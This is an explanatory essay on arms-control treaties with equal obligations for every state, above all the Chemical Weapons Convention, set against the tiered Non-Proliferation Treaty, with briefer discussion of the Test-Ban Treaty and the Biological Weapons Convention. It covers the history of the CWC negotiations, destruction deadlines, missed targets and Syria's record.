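# Arms-Control Treaties with the Same Obligations for Every State: The Chemical Weapons Convention, the Test-Ban Treaty and a Possible AI Prohibition

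## Two kinds of arms-control treaty and how to tell them apart

An arms-control treaty is an agreement between states to limit or give up a kind of weapon. Some treaties open to every state are tiered, meaning they sort members into classes with different rights or duties. Others are equal-obligation treaties, which put the same prohibition, in the same words, on every member. Diplomats call these "non-discriminatory". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) is the standard example of a tiered treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 (CWC) and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT) are equal-obligation treaties. A worldwide prohibition on advanced artificial intelligence, which some researchers and campaigners now propose, would have to follow one of these patterns or mix them.

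The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. The date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no other state can ever qualify. The CWC has no such cutoff or class. Its first article begins "Each State Party", and the prohibitions that follow apply equally to the United States and Fiji. Jean Pascal Zanders draws this contrast in *NPT Article VI and BTWC Article IX*, describing the CWC as a disarmament treaty, which abolishes a whole category of weapon and makes no exception for any state, powerful or weak.

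The NPT divides duties between its two classes as follows.

| Subject | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Must not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them (Article I) | Must not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them (Article II) |
| Inspection | No duty to accept it | Must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use (Article III) |
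| Disarmament | Must negotiate in good faith (Article VI) | The same duty, in the same words |
| Changes to the treaty | Each one's approval is necessary (Article VIII) | A state's approval is necessary only while it sits on the inspecting agency's Board of Governors |

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the five nuclear-weapon states outside the ban in Article II, but no article grants them a right to nuclear weapons. The treaty calls for negotiations on disarmament without setting a deadline.

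### The charge of discrimination

India has pressed the complaint longest and most fully. It exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, seven years too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, and it has never joined the treaty. Jaswant Singh wrote *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998) as an adviser to India's prime minister, a few months after India's tests of May 1998. Singh asked why deterrence would not work for India if it works for Western states. Singh's main objection was to the 1995 decision by NPT members to extend the treaty indefinitely, which in Singh's view made five arsenals permanently legitimate. The proposed remedy was either disarmament or "equal security" for everyone. Ajit Kumar Panja, in *Regarding Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference*, told India's parliament in 2000 that only agreements based on equality and non-discrimination could bring lasting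 non-proliferation.

India's position has hardly changed since. In October 2025 its Permanent Mission to the UN again ruled out joining as a non-nuclear-weapon state and added that treaties bind states only by free consent (*India's Explanation of Vote*, 2025). India instead asks for a treaty that looks much like the CWC. The mission's *India Thematic Statement* (2022) calls for a Nuclear Weapons Convention and describes it in words that follow the CWC's full title almost exactly.

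*NPT@50*, from the New Delhi defence institute IDSA, examines Indian government papers from April 1968, which suggest that India's objections to the treaty owed much to national interest. The government had decided to refuse the treaty before the United States and the Soviet Union tabled their joint draft. M. A. Husain, who represented India in the negotiations, privately thought it hard to justify putting disarmament measures into a treaty about the spread of weapons. He still advised keeping up a related argument, that the NPT did nothing to stop existing arsenals from growing, in order to "justify our decision not to sign NPT". A committee of senior officials wanted India to vote for any stronger disarmament terms and then object that they did not go far enough. The NPT recognised China, which had fought India in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, as a nuclear-weapon state, while India had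 missed the cut-off for that status.

So India might well have stayed out of a fairer treaty too. Still, the complaint of unfairness is not necessarily empty. Nina Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), points out that states with no nuclear weapons programme regularly make it, which is hard to explain if it is only a pretext for seeking nuclear weapons.

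Defenders of the NPT argue that rules may be unequal if there is a principled basis for the inequality, and that the treaty's bargain provides one: most states forgo nuclear weapons, and in exchange the five pursue disarmament and everyone gets access to peaceful nuclear technology. Tannenwald accepts this in principle but thinks the bargain has weakened, because non-nuclear states have come to see the treaty as a way of managing the status quo for the benefit of the five. A second defence is based on consequences. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2005) saw a strong moral case for stopping further spread because the added risk falls on everyone, but also held that the five have obligations, including to reduce the role of nuclear weapons and to avoid new programmes that suggest their use. Christopher Ford, a former US non-proliferation official, goes further in an essay for the Hudson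 Institute, arguing that if nuclear weapons threaten civilisation, an unfair arrangement that prevents catastrophe is a perfectly good one, and that giving the weapons to more states for the sake of fairness would be no solution.

Ford's argument seems right against anyone who wants more nuclear powers. It gives less support to the NPT's particular terms, since abolishing nuclear weapons on equal terms would also avert catastrophe if states could make abolition last. Ford also concedes that complaints of unfairness will continue to affect diplomacy. These complaints matter for legitimacy, which a rule has when those it binds accept it as rightful, rather than obeying it out of fear or for gain.

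### Sovereign equality, and three things "equal" can mean

The complaint rests on the principle of sovereign equality, which holds that states have the same legal standing whatever their power. The UN Charter of 1945 makes this principle the basis of the organisation, and the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (1970) specifies that states have "equal rights and duties" despite economic, social and political differences. *Sovereign Equality* (2020), by Martti Koskenniemi and Ville Kari, traces the idea to Enlightenment jurists such as Emer de Vattel, who wrote in 1758 that a dwarf is as much a man as a giant, and a small republic as much a sovereign state as the most powerful kingdom.

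The principle allows tiered treaties, since states can consent to unequal terms, as the non-nuclear members of the NPT did, but it requires whoever proposes the tiers to justify them. It also leaves open what equality should cover. Koskenniemi and Kari recount that, in the talks on the 1970 declaration, many Western delegates wanted the text to restate the legal equality of states and little else, while newly independent countries wanted it to address the actual inequality of wealth and power between states.

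An arms-control treaty can be equal in three senses. Equality of wording means that the text gives every party the same duty. In Article I of the CTBT, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints in *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), "Each State Party undertakes not to carry out" any nuclear explosion. Equality of burden means that compliance is about equally hard for every party. The CWC gives all parties the same duty to destroy their chemical weapons, but this meant years of work for the United States and Russia and none for a state that had no such weapons. Equality of outcome means that the treaty leaves the parties in comparable positions. The five nuclear-weapon states had carried out more than 2,000 tests before the CTBT opened for signature. Singh denied that the treaty achieves equality of outcome, arguing that a ban at that point confirmed the nuclear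 status quo.

Equal wording was evidently not enough to make India join a treaty, and an unequal burden did not always keep it out. India joined the CWC at the start, although it had a chemical stockpile to declare and destroy and so bore part of the unequal burden itself. It refused to join the CTBT, whose central ban is worded just as equally.

### The chemical and test-ban treaties

Signature, ratification and entry into force are separate legal steps, each with its own date. A government signs a treaty to show that it accepts the text and intends to join. Signing does not yet bind the state to the treaty's obligations, but the state should do nothing in the meantime to defeat the treaty's purpose. The state commits itself by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in its parliament, and depositing a document that confirms the ratification. The obligations apply only once the treaty enters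 into force, which makes it legally binding on the states that have ratified it. Each treaty sets its own condition for entry into force. The NPT required ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and forty other signatories, and it entered into force in March 1970.

The CWC forbids its members to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. It opened for signature on 13 January 1993, entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has no end date, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, receives members' declarations and inspects the sites they declare. A member that suspects another of cheating can request an inspection of any site on the other's territory. After the United States announced in July 2023 that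 it had destroyed the last of its stock, the OPCW counted every declared stockpile as destroyed.

The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions, including civilian ones, according to CTBTO's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. It does not ban the weapons, so a state can keep a nuclear arsenal and still comply. It also rules out reservations, the statements by which a joining state exempts itself from part of a treaty. After India refused to join a consensus on the final draft negotiated in Geneva, Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996, according to UNODA. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September. It has still not entered into force, because 44 named states must all ratify it and several have not. Meanwhile, the signatories run a Preparatory Commission in Vienna, which is building the worldwide monitoring network that the treaty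 calls for.

### Seven questions

A treaty can ban the same things for every member and still favour some members in its inspections, voting rules or trade terms. The seven questions below cover the areas where inequality usually appears. A "no" to any of them means the treaty is unequal.

1. Does the treaty ban the same conduct for every party? Under a "no", some members may lawfully do what others may not, as when the NPT forbids only non-nuclear-weapon states to make nuclear weapons.
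2. Must every party give up what the others may not acquire? A "no" here is grandfathering: states that got the weapon before a cut-off date keep it.
3. Are inspections alike? In the NPT they are not. Safeguards cover all the nuclear facilities of non-nuclear members, while the five volunteer for them and, as Tannenwald notes, inspectors see only a tiny fraction of theirs.
4. Do votes count alike? A "no" means that some members hold a veto. Any one of the five can stop an NPT amendment that every other party supports.
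5. Does every state have the same power over entry into force? Where the answer is "no", the treaty waits for particular states, and one of them can keep it from binding anybody.
6. Do members trade on equal terms? Some CWC members say "no", because the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls, restricts sales of chemicals and equipment even to members in good standing, as NTI reports.
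7. Is enforcement alike? A "no" means that breaches by some members have consequences and breaches by others do not. The UN Security Council has the task of enforcing the NPT's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, but by Tannenwald's account no institution monitors whether the five disarm.

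## Writing a ban with no exempt states

The wording of a treaty's first article largely determines whether the treaty bans the same conduct for every party, and whether every party must give up what the others may not acquire. Article I of the CWC, as reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, has five paragraphs. The first lists what a member must never do, the next three list what it must destroy, and the last covers tear gas and similar agents.

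The Convention's prohibitions open with the words "never under any circumstances", which close a gap in an older treaty. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, but not making or storing it, and some states, including the United States, joined on the condition that they could use gas if an enemy used it first. That condition is a reason to own gas, since a state cannot retaliate with weapons it does not have. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the Geneva negotiations from the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that a few delegations wanted to keep the right to retaliate under the new treaty and that most others opposed them. The opponents prevailed, so a member may not use chemical weapons even against a state that has just used them or one that never joined.

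Paragraph 1 contains four prohibitions:

- (a) No member may develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons, or transfer them to anyone. For equality the important verb is "retain". The NPT forbids nobody to keep nuclear weapons, so the five could join with their arsenals intact.
- (b) No member may use chemical weapons.
- (c) No member may make military preparations to use them. In 1979 the negotiators had still not settled whether to ban planning for chemical warfare. Training soldiers to survive a gas attack remains lawful.
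- (d) No member may assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty forbids. "Anyone" includes states outside the treaty, so a member cannot build a nerve-gas plant for a friendly non-member.

Paragraphs 2 to 4 require each member to destroy its chemical weapons, any that it abandoned on another member's territory, and its factories for making them. The duty covers what a state "owns or possesses" and anything under its jurisdiction or control, so if one member stores its weapons on another's territory, both are responsible for destroying them. The clause on abandoned weapons, which puts the duty on the state that left them behind, mattered to former colonies. Bernauer mentions chemical weapons that the Dutch army left in Indonesia, which the two countries destroyed together in 1979, and notes that some developing countries lacked the money and expertise for such work.

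Paragraph 5 is a compromise that bars members from using riot control agents "as a method of warfare" but lets their police use them. As late as May 1991, Australia's ambassador to the talks, Paul O'Sullivan, expected the treaty not to cover tear gas at all because no consensus was in sight, according to *Confidential Conference Notes* (1991) from a meeting in Switzerland.

Article XXII bars reservations to any of the convention's articles. Without this rule, governments could have reintroduced exceptions as they joined, as they did with the Geneva Protocol. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, objected in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994) that the rule attacked the prerogatives of the US Senate, which often attaches reservations to the treaties it approves. It does limit the Senate's power, but if the Senate could exempt the United States from one article, it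 would have to expect other parliaments to do the same for their countries.

### A definition based on purpose

A ban on chemical weapons depends on what counts as one, which is hard to define. Almost any plant that produces insecticides could also produce nerve agents, which work on the same principle, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Accord Reducing Chemical Arms to Be Signed Today* (1990). Banning all dangerous chemicals would therefore close much of the industry. Negotiators considered several alternatives in the 1970s. Japan wanted a list of relevant chemicals, and West Germany proposed scoring each substance for its suitability as a weapon, using toxicity and properties such as volatility. But a state could evade a list by inventing an agent that is not on it.

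By 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to define chemical weapons by purpose, with toxicity as a supplementary test, and the final treaty keeps this approach. Article II of the convention (University of Oslo copy, 1993) defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm "through its chemical action on life processes", wherever it comes from and however it is made. Such a chemical, or an ingredient for one, is a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and domestic law enforcement. Shells and other devices designed to release toxic chemicals as weapons also count as chemical weapons, even when empty.

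Hydrogen cyanide, for example, is lethal, but commercial plants produce it. A 1991 study for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, cited in the Heritage paper, described a scenario in which a government diverts some of a plant's output into underground tanks for later use in weapons. Under Article II, only the hydrogen cyanide in the tanks would be a chemical weapon, even though it is identical to the rest of the plant's output. The test of quantity gives inspectors something to measure, since they cannot see intentions. The draft of early 1990, for instance, allowed a laboratory to make up to 100 grams a year of the most dangerous agents for medical research, a purpose that could hardly explain a government's having several tons of nerve agent.

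The Chemical Weapons Convention contains lists, called schedules, that determine which chemicals and facilities are subject to routine inspection. A substance on no schedule is still a weapon if someone intends to poison people with it. Article VI gives every member the right to make, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes.

The definition also helps keep the ban equal, because a chemical's legality depends on its purpose, whichever state holds it. Any member may keep small amounts to test gas masks, but none may keep a stock to deter its enemies, since deterrence is not a permitted purpose. The drawback is that a lawful chemical can become unlawful without any physical change if its intended purpose changes. The 1991 contractor study described detecting most kinds of cheating as "highly unlikely if not impossible". That may be too pessimistic, but a purpose-based ban does depend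 heavily on its inspectors.

### How the treaty nearly became tiered

For several years it was in doubt whether the Chemical Weapons Convention would treat all states equally. France made the first serious proposal for an exception in 1987. It suggested that each interested party could produce or acquire a "security stockpile", at undeclared locations, and keep it until the last two years of a ten-year destruction period. The French delegation mentioned 1,000 to 2,000 tons. France argued that if every state destroyed equal quantities each year, one with a small stock would soon have nothing while the superpowers still had plenty. Almost all the other delegations objected, mainly because the plan would legalise new arsenals and encourage the spread of chemical weapons, and France withdrew it. Although the plan was an exception to the ban, it would have applied equally to all parties, because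 even those that had never owned a stockpile could have had one.

Many governments feared that the treaty would let only some states keep chemical weapons. In May 1989, Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva wrote in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Kamal, 1989) that developing countries most feared another non-proliferation instrument with two classes of states: "responsible" developed countries, whose stockpiles the treaty would somehow legitimise, and "irresponsible" developing ones, which would have to go along with this.

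In a speech to the UN General Assembly four months later, President George H. W. Bush made an offer that came close to this (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1989). He said the United States would destroy 98 percent of its chemical weapons in the treaty's first eight years if the Soviet Union joined, and the rest within ten years, "once all nations capable of building chemical weapons sign". Even before there was a treaty, it would eliminate more than 80 percent if the Soviet Union came down to an equal level.

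Bernauer estimated the remaining 2 percent at perhaps 500 to 800 tons. He also saw a practical difficulty, since nobody had defined a capable state. Bush put the number of countries that had chemical weapons or could make them at more than 20, but a state with a pesticide industry might qualify even if it had never considered making nerve gas. It was also unclear how a treaty could provide for the wait until the last capable state joined.

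The Soviet Union welcomed the offer but rejected the condition on the 2 percent. It proposed that both countries stop producing chemical weapons, renounce any use of them, and radically cut or even destroy their stockpiles before the treaty was complete. The Americans replied that total destruction at that stage would give other states less reason to join. They were also informally considering whether to keep making chemical weapons after the treaty took effect, because their programme for new binary munitions (which mix two less dangerous ingredients in flight) was behind schedule. Washington dropped that idea in February 1990, but the two governments still disagreed about the last 2 percent.

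At a summit in Washington on 1 June 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each by the end of 2002 (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1990). Once a worldwide treaty was in force, they would cut their stocks to 500 tons each by the end of its eighth year. They would also propose that the treaty's members hold a special conference at that point to decide whether enough states had joined for the remaining stocks to be eliminated. Charles Flowerree, a former American negotiator, told the Los Angeles Times that Moscow had accepted the residual stocks in exchange for an end to American production.

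Under an attached statement, a decision to destroy the rest would need a majority of the members present at the conference. That majority would have to include every state present that had declared publicly before 31 December 1991 that it possessed chemical weapons, signed the treaty within thirty days of its opening, and become a party within a year of its entry into force. If 100 members attended and 99 voted for destruction but the United States did not, both superpowers could keep their 500 tons.

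When the two presidents signed, only their countries had admitted to having chemical weapons. Any other state could have earned the same veto only by announcing that it had them too, so a country that had never made any could not qualify. The plan therefore gave states unequal voting power as well as unequal rights to keep weapons, and like the NPT it set no deadline for ending the privilege. The conference might have voted for elimination on time, but the members without chemical weapons could not have forced it to.

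The bilateral agreement never entered into force. The two governments missed their deadline of the end of 1990 for settling its inspection procedures, and by then events in the Persian Gulf were changing the American position. Iraq, which had used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population, had invaded Kuwait in August. In October Bush told the UN that the crisis showed the need for "an absolute, worldwide ban" (Tucker, 2011, *U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson reports in the *Confidential Conference Notes* that during the crisis Washington deliberately did not reaffirm its policy of retaliation in kind. Meselson thought this probably reflected a decision not to answer an Iraqi gas attack with gas. His account is second-hand, but it fits what Bush did nine days after the conference ended.

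In his *Statement on Chemical Weapons* of 13 May 1991, Bush (1991) announced that the United States was "formally forswearing the use of chemical weapons for any reason, including retaliation", from the day the convention entered into force. The United States also committed itself "unconditionally" to destroying all its stocks within ten years of that date. It dropped its earlier conditions that the Soviet Union join and that all capable states sign. To put pressure on hold-outs, it would instead propose that members refuse to trade in weapons-related materials with states outside the treaty.

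Fifteen months later the negotiators had a complete draft, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. The Heritage paper regretted the decision but agreed that it and a second American concession, on inspections, had put the talks "on the fast track".

### For and against a reserve

A drafter facing the same choice will hear roughly the argument for a reserve that the Heritage Foundation made in 1994, when the Senate was considering the CWC. Its paper proposed a new treaty modelled on the NPT, with the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as "weapons states".

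Heritage mainly argued that the United States needed chemical weapons as insurance against countries that stayed out of the treaty. Nobody can force a country to join, and those most interested in chemical weapons, probably including Syria and North Korea, are the least likely to do so. If law-abiding states disarm anyway, the hold-outs gain a military advantage. Heritage also argued that the threat of retaliation deters gas attacks, and credited Allied threats to reply in kind, above all President Roosevelt's, with keeping gas off the battlefields of the Second World War. Without chemical weapons, in its view, the United States would have to answer a gas attack with a larger conventional war or with nuclear weapons, and relying on nuclear weapons might make nuclear war more likely. Heritage added that American troops, who fight all over the world, face a greater risk of gas attack than Costa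 Rica's small constabulary, and that a treaty with the same obligations for both countries ignores this difference.

The case against a reserve is that other states would copy it. If 500 tons of chemical weapons make the United States safer, they would presumably make Iran or Pakistan safer too, and a government that wants them could use the American reasoning to justify keeping its own. Any capable state could also prolong the reserve by staying out of the treaty.

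Heritage was right that some states would stay out. As of 2015, according to Voice of America, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had neither signed nor joined, and Israel had signed without ratifying. But these absences also count against the reserve. When the special conference would have met in 2005, Egypt, Iraq, North Korea and Syria were all outside the treaty. Bush's original condition would have remained unmet long after that, making the reserve hard to distinguish from a permanent right. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, under the threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. Its forces went on to use chemical weapons while it was a member. A few hundred tons of American nerve gas would have done little to bring Syria into the treaty or to stop it from violating the treaty afterwards.

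The Gulf War weakens the argument about retaliation. Iraq had chemical weapons and did not use them against the coalition, although the United States had probably ruled out retaliating with its own. Participants in the 1991 meeting disagreed about what the Americans had threatened instead. One spoke of nuclear retaliation, while Meselson had heard that the threat was to occupy Baghdad. The evidence is not conclusive, because the United States still owned a large chemical stockpile and Iraq could not be sure that it would stay in storage. And if the threat was nuclear, Heritage's worry about reliance on nuclear weapons had some basis. Still, the United States has so many other ways to punish an attacker that it has little need for chemical weapons. The retaliation argument is stronger for weaker states, so a treaty that accepted it would have trouble limiting the exemption to five states.

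The claim that a reserve would have encouraged others is harder to test, because the reserve was dropped before any state had to decide whether to join. By June 1994, 157 states had signed, but it is unknown how many would have signed a tiered treaty. India, which joined the CWC, could at least have refused a tiered treaty on the same ground it has always used against the NPT. Equal obligations also had limited appeal for some Middle Eastern states. Kamal had warned in 1989 that they resented giving up a chemical option while their neighbour, Israel, faced no equal pressure over its nuclear one. No wording in a chemical treaty could have removed that grievance.

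On balance, the argument against the reserve looks better, mostly because the United States would have gained so little from it. The country did not finish destroying its stockpile until 2023, so for years it had far more than 500 tons anyway. But it held those weapons under inspection and had a duty to destroy them, so no other state could cite them as a right the treaty gave the United States.

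### The Biological Weapons Convention

Heritage's best historical evidence was the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC), which also imposes the same obligations on every member. It forbids them to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Like the CWC, it defines the ban by purpose, covering germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The BWC has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

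The Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty from the start, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued. The United States, which had destroyed its own biological arsenal, voiced suspicions of the Soviet Union from the early 1980s but never took a complaint to the Security Council, because Moscow would have vetoed any action. A US government report of January 1993 also listed China, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Taiwan as definite or possible violators. Heritage compared this record with that of the NPT, under which only a handful of countries beyond the five recognised weapons states had obtained nuclear weapons, and concluded that a treaty with recognised weapons states works better than one without.

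Comparing the NPT with the BWC does not isolate the effect of equal obligations. The NPT has both safeguards inspections and tiers of states, and the BWC has neither, so the difference in results could come from the inspections, the tiers, or the fact that a nuclear bomb is much harder to make than a culture of anthrax. An American reserve of biological weapons would not have exposed the Soviet programme, and recognising the Soviet Union as a biological weapons state would have made the programme legal without stopping it.

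Inspectors might have exposed it, though this is uncertain because much of the work went on inside an organisation that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Participants at a 1991 conference of the Ditchley Foundation, a British discussion forum, noted that biological weapons are especially hard to police because disease occurs naturally, research is legitimate and concealment is easy. The United States and Britain had refused since the early 1970s to accept such a simple treaty for chemical weapons, partly because they thought gas more useful in war than germs. The CWC, which they eventually signed, has a verification annex of more than 100 pages.

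## Making states destroy the weapons they already have

Part of that annex sets the rules for possessor states, those that have chemical weapons when they join. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces it in *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A possessor state has 30 days from the day the convention takes effect for it to declare all its chemical weapons, including the weight of each chemical and the coordinates of each store. After that, the weapons may leave the store only to go to a destruction plant. The state may maintain them under OPCW monitoring but may not replace the poison or the shell bodies, so the stockpile ages.

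Each state chooses its own method of destruction, though it may not dump the weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. The deadlines depend on the kind of weapon. Category 1 covers weapons based on Schedule 1 chemicals, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX, which have high military value and little industrial use. A possessor must destroy at least 1 percent of these within three years of the treaty's entry into force, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and all of them within ten. It must destroy weapons based on other chemicals, such as phosgene, and empty munitions within five years, in equal annual instalments. The Category 1 timetable starts slowly because states first had to build and test their destruction plants, and it leaves more than half the stock for the last three years.

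The percentages deal with the worry behind France's 1987 proposal for a security stockpile. The United States declared 27,771 metric tons of Category 1 weapons and India 1,044. If each had destroyed 1,044 tons in the first year, India would have had nothing left and the United States 26,727 tons. If both had followed the percentage schedule exactly, the United States would still have had 15,274 tons after seven years and India 574, the same ratio as at the start. Both would have reached zero on the same day.

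The ten-year deadline for destroying weapons ran from the treaty's entry into force, not from the date a state joined, so it fell on 29 April 2007 for every state that had joined by then. A government could not gain time by ratifying late. States that joined after April 2007 had to destroy their weapons "as soon as possible", in an order decided by the Executive Council, the OPCW's 41-member governing body.

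Article IV of the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1993) requires each state to pay for destroying its weapons. The state must also pay for the inspectors who verify the work, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise. The one exception to the duty to destroy is that a state may leave alone any chemical weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1977 or that anyone dumped at sea before 1985. This exemption applies equally to every state, but it most benefits those that once had large stocks to get rid of.

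A state that expects to miss one of the early targets can ask for more time at least 180 days before it, but an extension does not move the next target. To extend the final deadline, a state had to apply within nine years of entry into force, giving its reasons and a detailed plan. The Executive Council makes a recommendation, and the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a seat, decides. The extension must be as short as possible and may "in no case" run past the fifteenth year, which ended on 29 April 2012. During the extension, the state must report on its progress every 90 days.

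### The missed deadlines

For the American stockpile, the schedule worked out as follows.

| Date due | Share of stockpile | Metric tons | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2000 | 1% | 278 | Met the target early |
| 29 April 2002 | 20% | 5,554 | Met it early, in 2001 |
| 29 April 2004 | 45% | 12,497 | Met it in 2007, with an extension |
| 29 April 2007 | 100% | 27,771 | Missed it and received an extension to 2012 |
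| 29 April 2012 (latest date allowed) | 100% | 27,771 | Had destroyed about 90%; finished in July 2023 |

The weapons left in 2012 were in Colorado and Kentucky, where residents had opposed incinerators and Congress had told the army to look for other methods. The Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance* gives the amount remaining in March 2020 as 1,731.8 tons, more than three times the reserve that the United States had given up in 1991. The United States took 26 years to destroy its stockpile, although the convention had set a ten-year deadline.

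Other possessors were late too. The Arms Control Association lists eight, with these Category 1 stockpiles:

| State | Declared (metric tons) | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 | July 2007 |
| South Korea | 605 | July 2008 |
| India | 1,044 | March 2009 |
| Libya | 26 | May 2013 |
| Russia | 40,000 | September 2017 |
| Iraq | Unknown | March 2018 |
| United States | 27,771 | July 2023 |
| Syria | 1,308 | Original stock destroyed; Syria has since declared more weapons |

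The known figures add up to about 70,800 tons, of which Russia and the United States had 96 percent. No possessor met the original deadline of April 2007. In December 2006 the OPCW had granted extensions to every possessor except Albania, which seemed close to finishing but missed the deadline by ten weeks. South Korea and India finished before the 2012 limit, but Libya, Russia and the United States did not.

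The other members could not lawfully give these three states more time, since the annex rules out any extension past 2012. In December 2011 the Conference adopted, by 101 votes to 1, a decision that avoided the word "extension". The Conference told the late states to finish in the shortest time possible, name a completion date and report more often, but did not find them in breach. Iran, whose soldiers Iraq had gassed in the 1980s, voted against the decision and accused the United States of violating the treaty.

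Iran had a good case on the text. Missing a deadline that a state may "in no case" exceed is hard to read as anything but non-compliance, and the members were plainly reluctant to say this of the two largest possessors. But it is unclear what a harsher response would have achieved. Both countries were spending heavily to destroy the weapons, inspectors could see what was left, and nobody seriously thought that either was keeping old shells for military reasons. The members also seem to have been fairly even in their leniency towards late destruction, since they gave the same treatment to Libya, which had 26 tons and no great influence.

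### Japan's abandoned weapons in China

The convention counts chemical weapons as abandoned if a state left them in another country after 1 January 1925 without that country's consent. The largest case is in China, where the Japanese army left chemical munitions behind at the end of the Second World War. Japanese estimates put the number at several hundred thousand shells, and Chinese estimates put it at about two million. Many are buried and corroded, so workers have to find them and dig them up before destroying them.

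Japan, which declared no stockpile of its own, has to pay for destroying the chemical weapons it abandoned in China and supply the technology, while China provides access and cooperation. Japan cannot use the exemption for weapons buried before 1977, because only the state on whose territory they are buried can choose to apply it. As with other stocks, destruction has run far past the treaty's deadlines. Under a decision of February 2012, the Director-General reports regularly to the Executive Council on abandoned weapons. The OPCW (2026) records that the Council considered the latest of these reports in March 2026, almost nineteen years after the original deadline, and that Japan briefed it on its own destruction work.

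The rule required a richer country to destroy the shells its army had left in China, by a set date and under inspection. The general principle of sovereign equality had not imposed such an obligation. Without the rule, China would have had to deal with the shells itself, because the treaty requires each state to destroy weapons "located in any place under its jurisdiction or control."

### Where the burden falls

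The CWC puts its stricter duties on states that have the weapon, unlike the NPT, which puts them on states without it. Only eight of the CWC's 193 members have declared stockpiles, and those eight had to open their arsenals to foreign inspectors, build special plants and destroy the weapons at their own expense. Article I required most of the others to destroy nothing, although states with a chemical industry have to make declarations about it and accept inspections.

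This was a good bargain for a state with nothing to destroy. It gave up an option that most such states had never used, and in return the states with the two largest chemical arsenals in the world destroyed them. It also got a deadline by which to judge the possessors. Any member of the CWC could say that the United States was in default from 30 April 2012, and by how many tons, and the United States had to answer for the delay at the OPCW until it finished. A non-nuclear member of the NPT can complain that the five nuclear-weapon states have been slow to disarm, but it cannot name the day on which they broke the treaty, because Article VI sets no deadline.

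When the United States finished destroying its stockpile in July 2023, no member had a declared stockpile left, so in this respect the treaty had produced equal outcomes as well as equal obligations. Syria has since declared more weapons and is still destroying them. But the schedule was probably not the only reason for this success. By 1991 the American government had concluded that it could do without chemical weapons, and much of the stock that Russia inherited from the Soviet Union was an expensive hazard. Either country would have resisted a ten-year deadline more if it had valued its chemical weapons as much as its nuclear missiles.

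### Syria

The OPCW can also act against members that hide or use chemical weapons. According to NTI, it can ask a state to correct a violation by a set date, restrict or suspend the state's rights, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, and refer serious violations to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Members have taken stronger measures against Syria than against any other state.

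Syria joined the convention on 14 September 2013. Foreign ships took its declared chemicals out of the country in 2014 and other states destroyed them, an early departure from the rule that possessors destroy their own weapons. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that those chemicals and all 27 declared production facilities have been destroyed. But over twelve years the OPCW raised 26 issues about gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration, and 19 were still open in May 2026. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW has information about more than 100 others.

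Meanwhile Syrian forces kept using gas. The Security Council had endorsed the plan to disarm Syria in 2013, but in November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, protected the Syrian government by vetoing the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW body that had been naming those responsible for attacks. In 2018 the Conference of CWC members, where no state has a veto, voted to set up an Investigation and Identification Team within the OPCW to take over the task.

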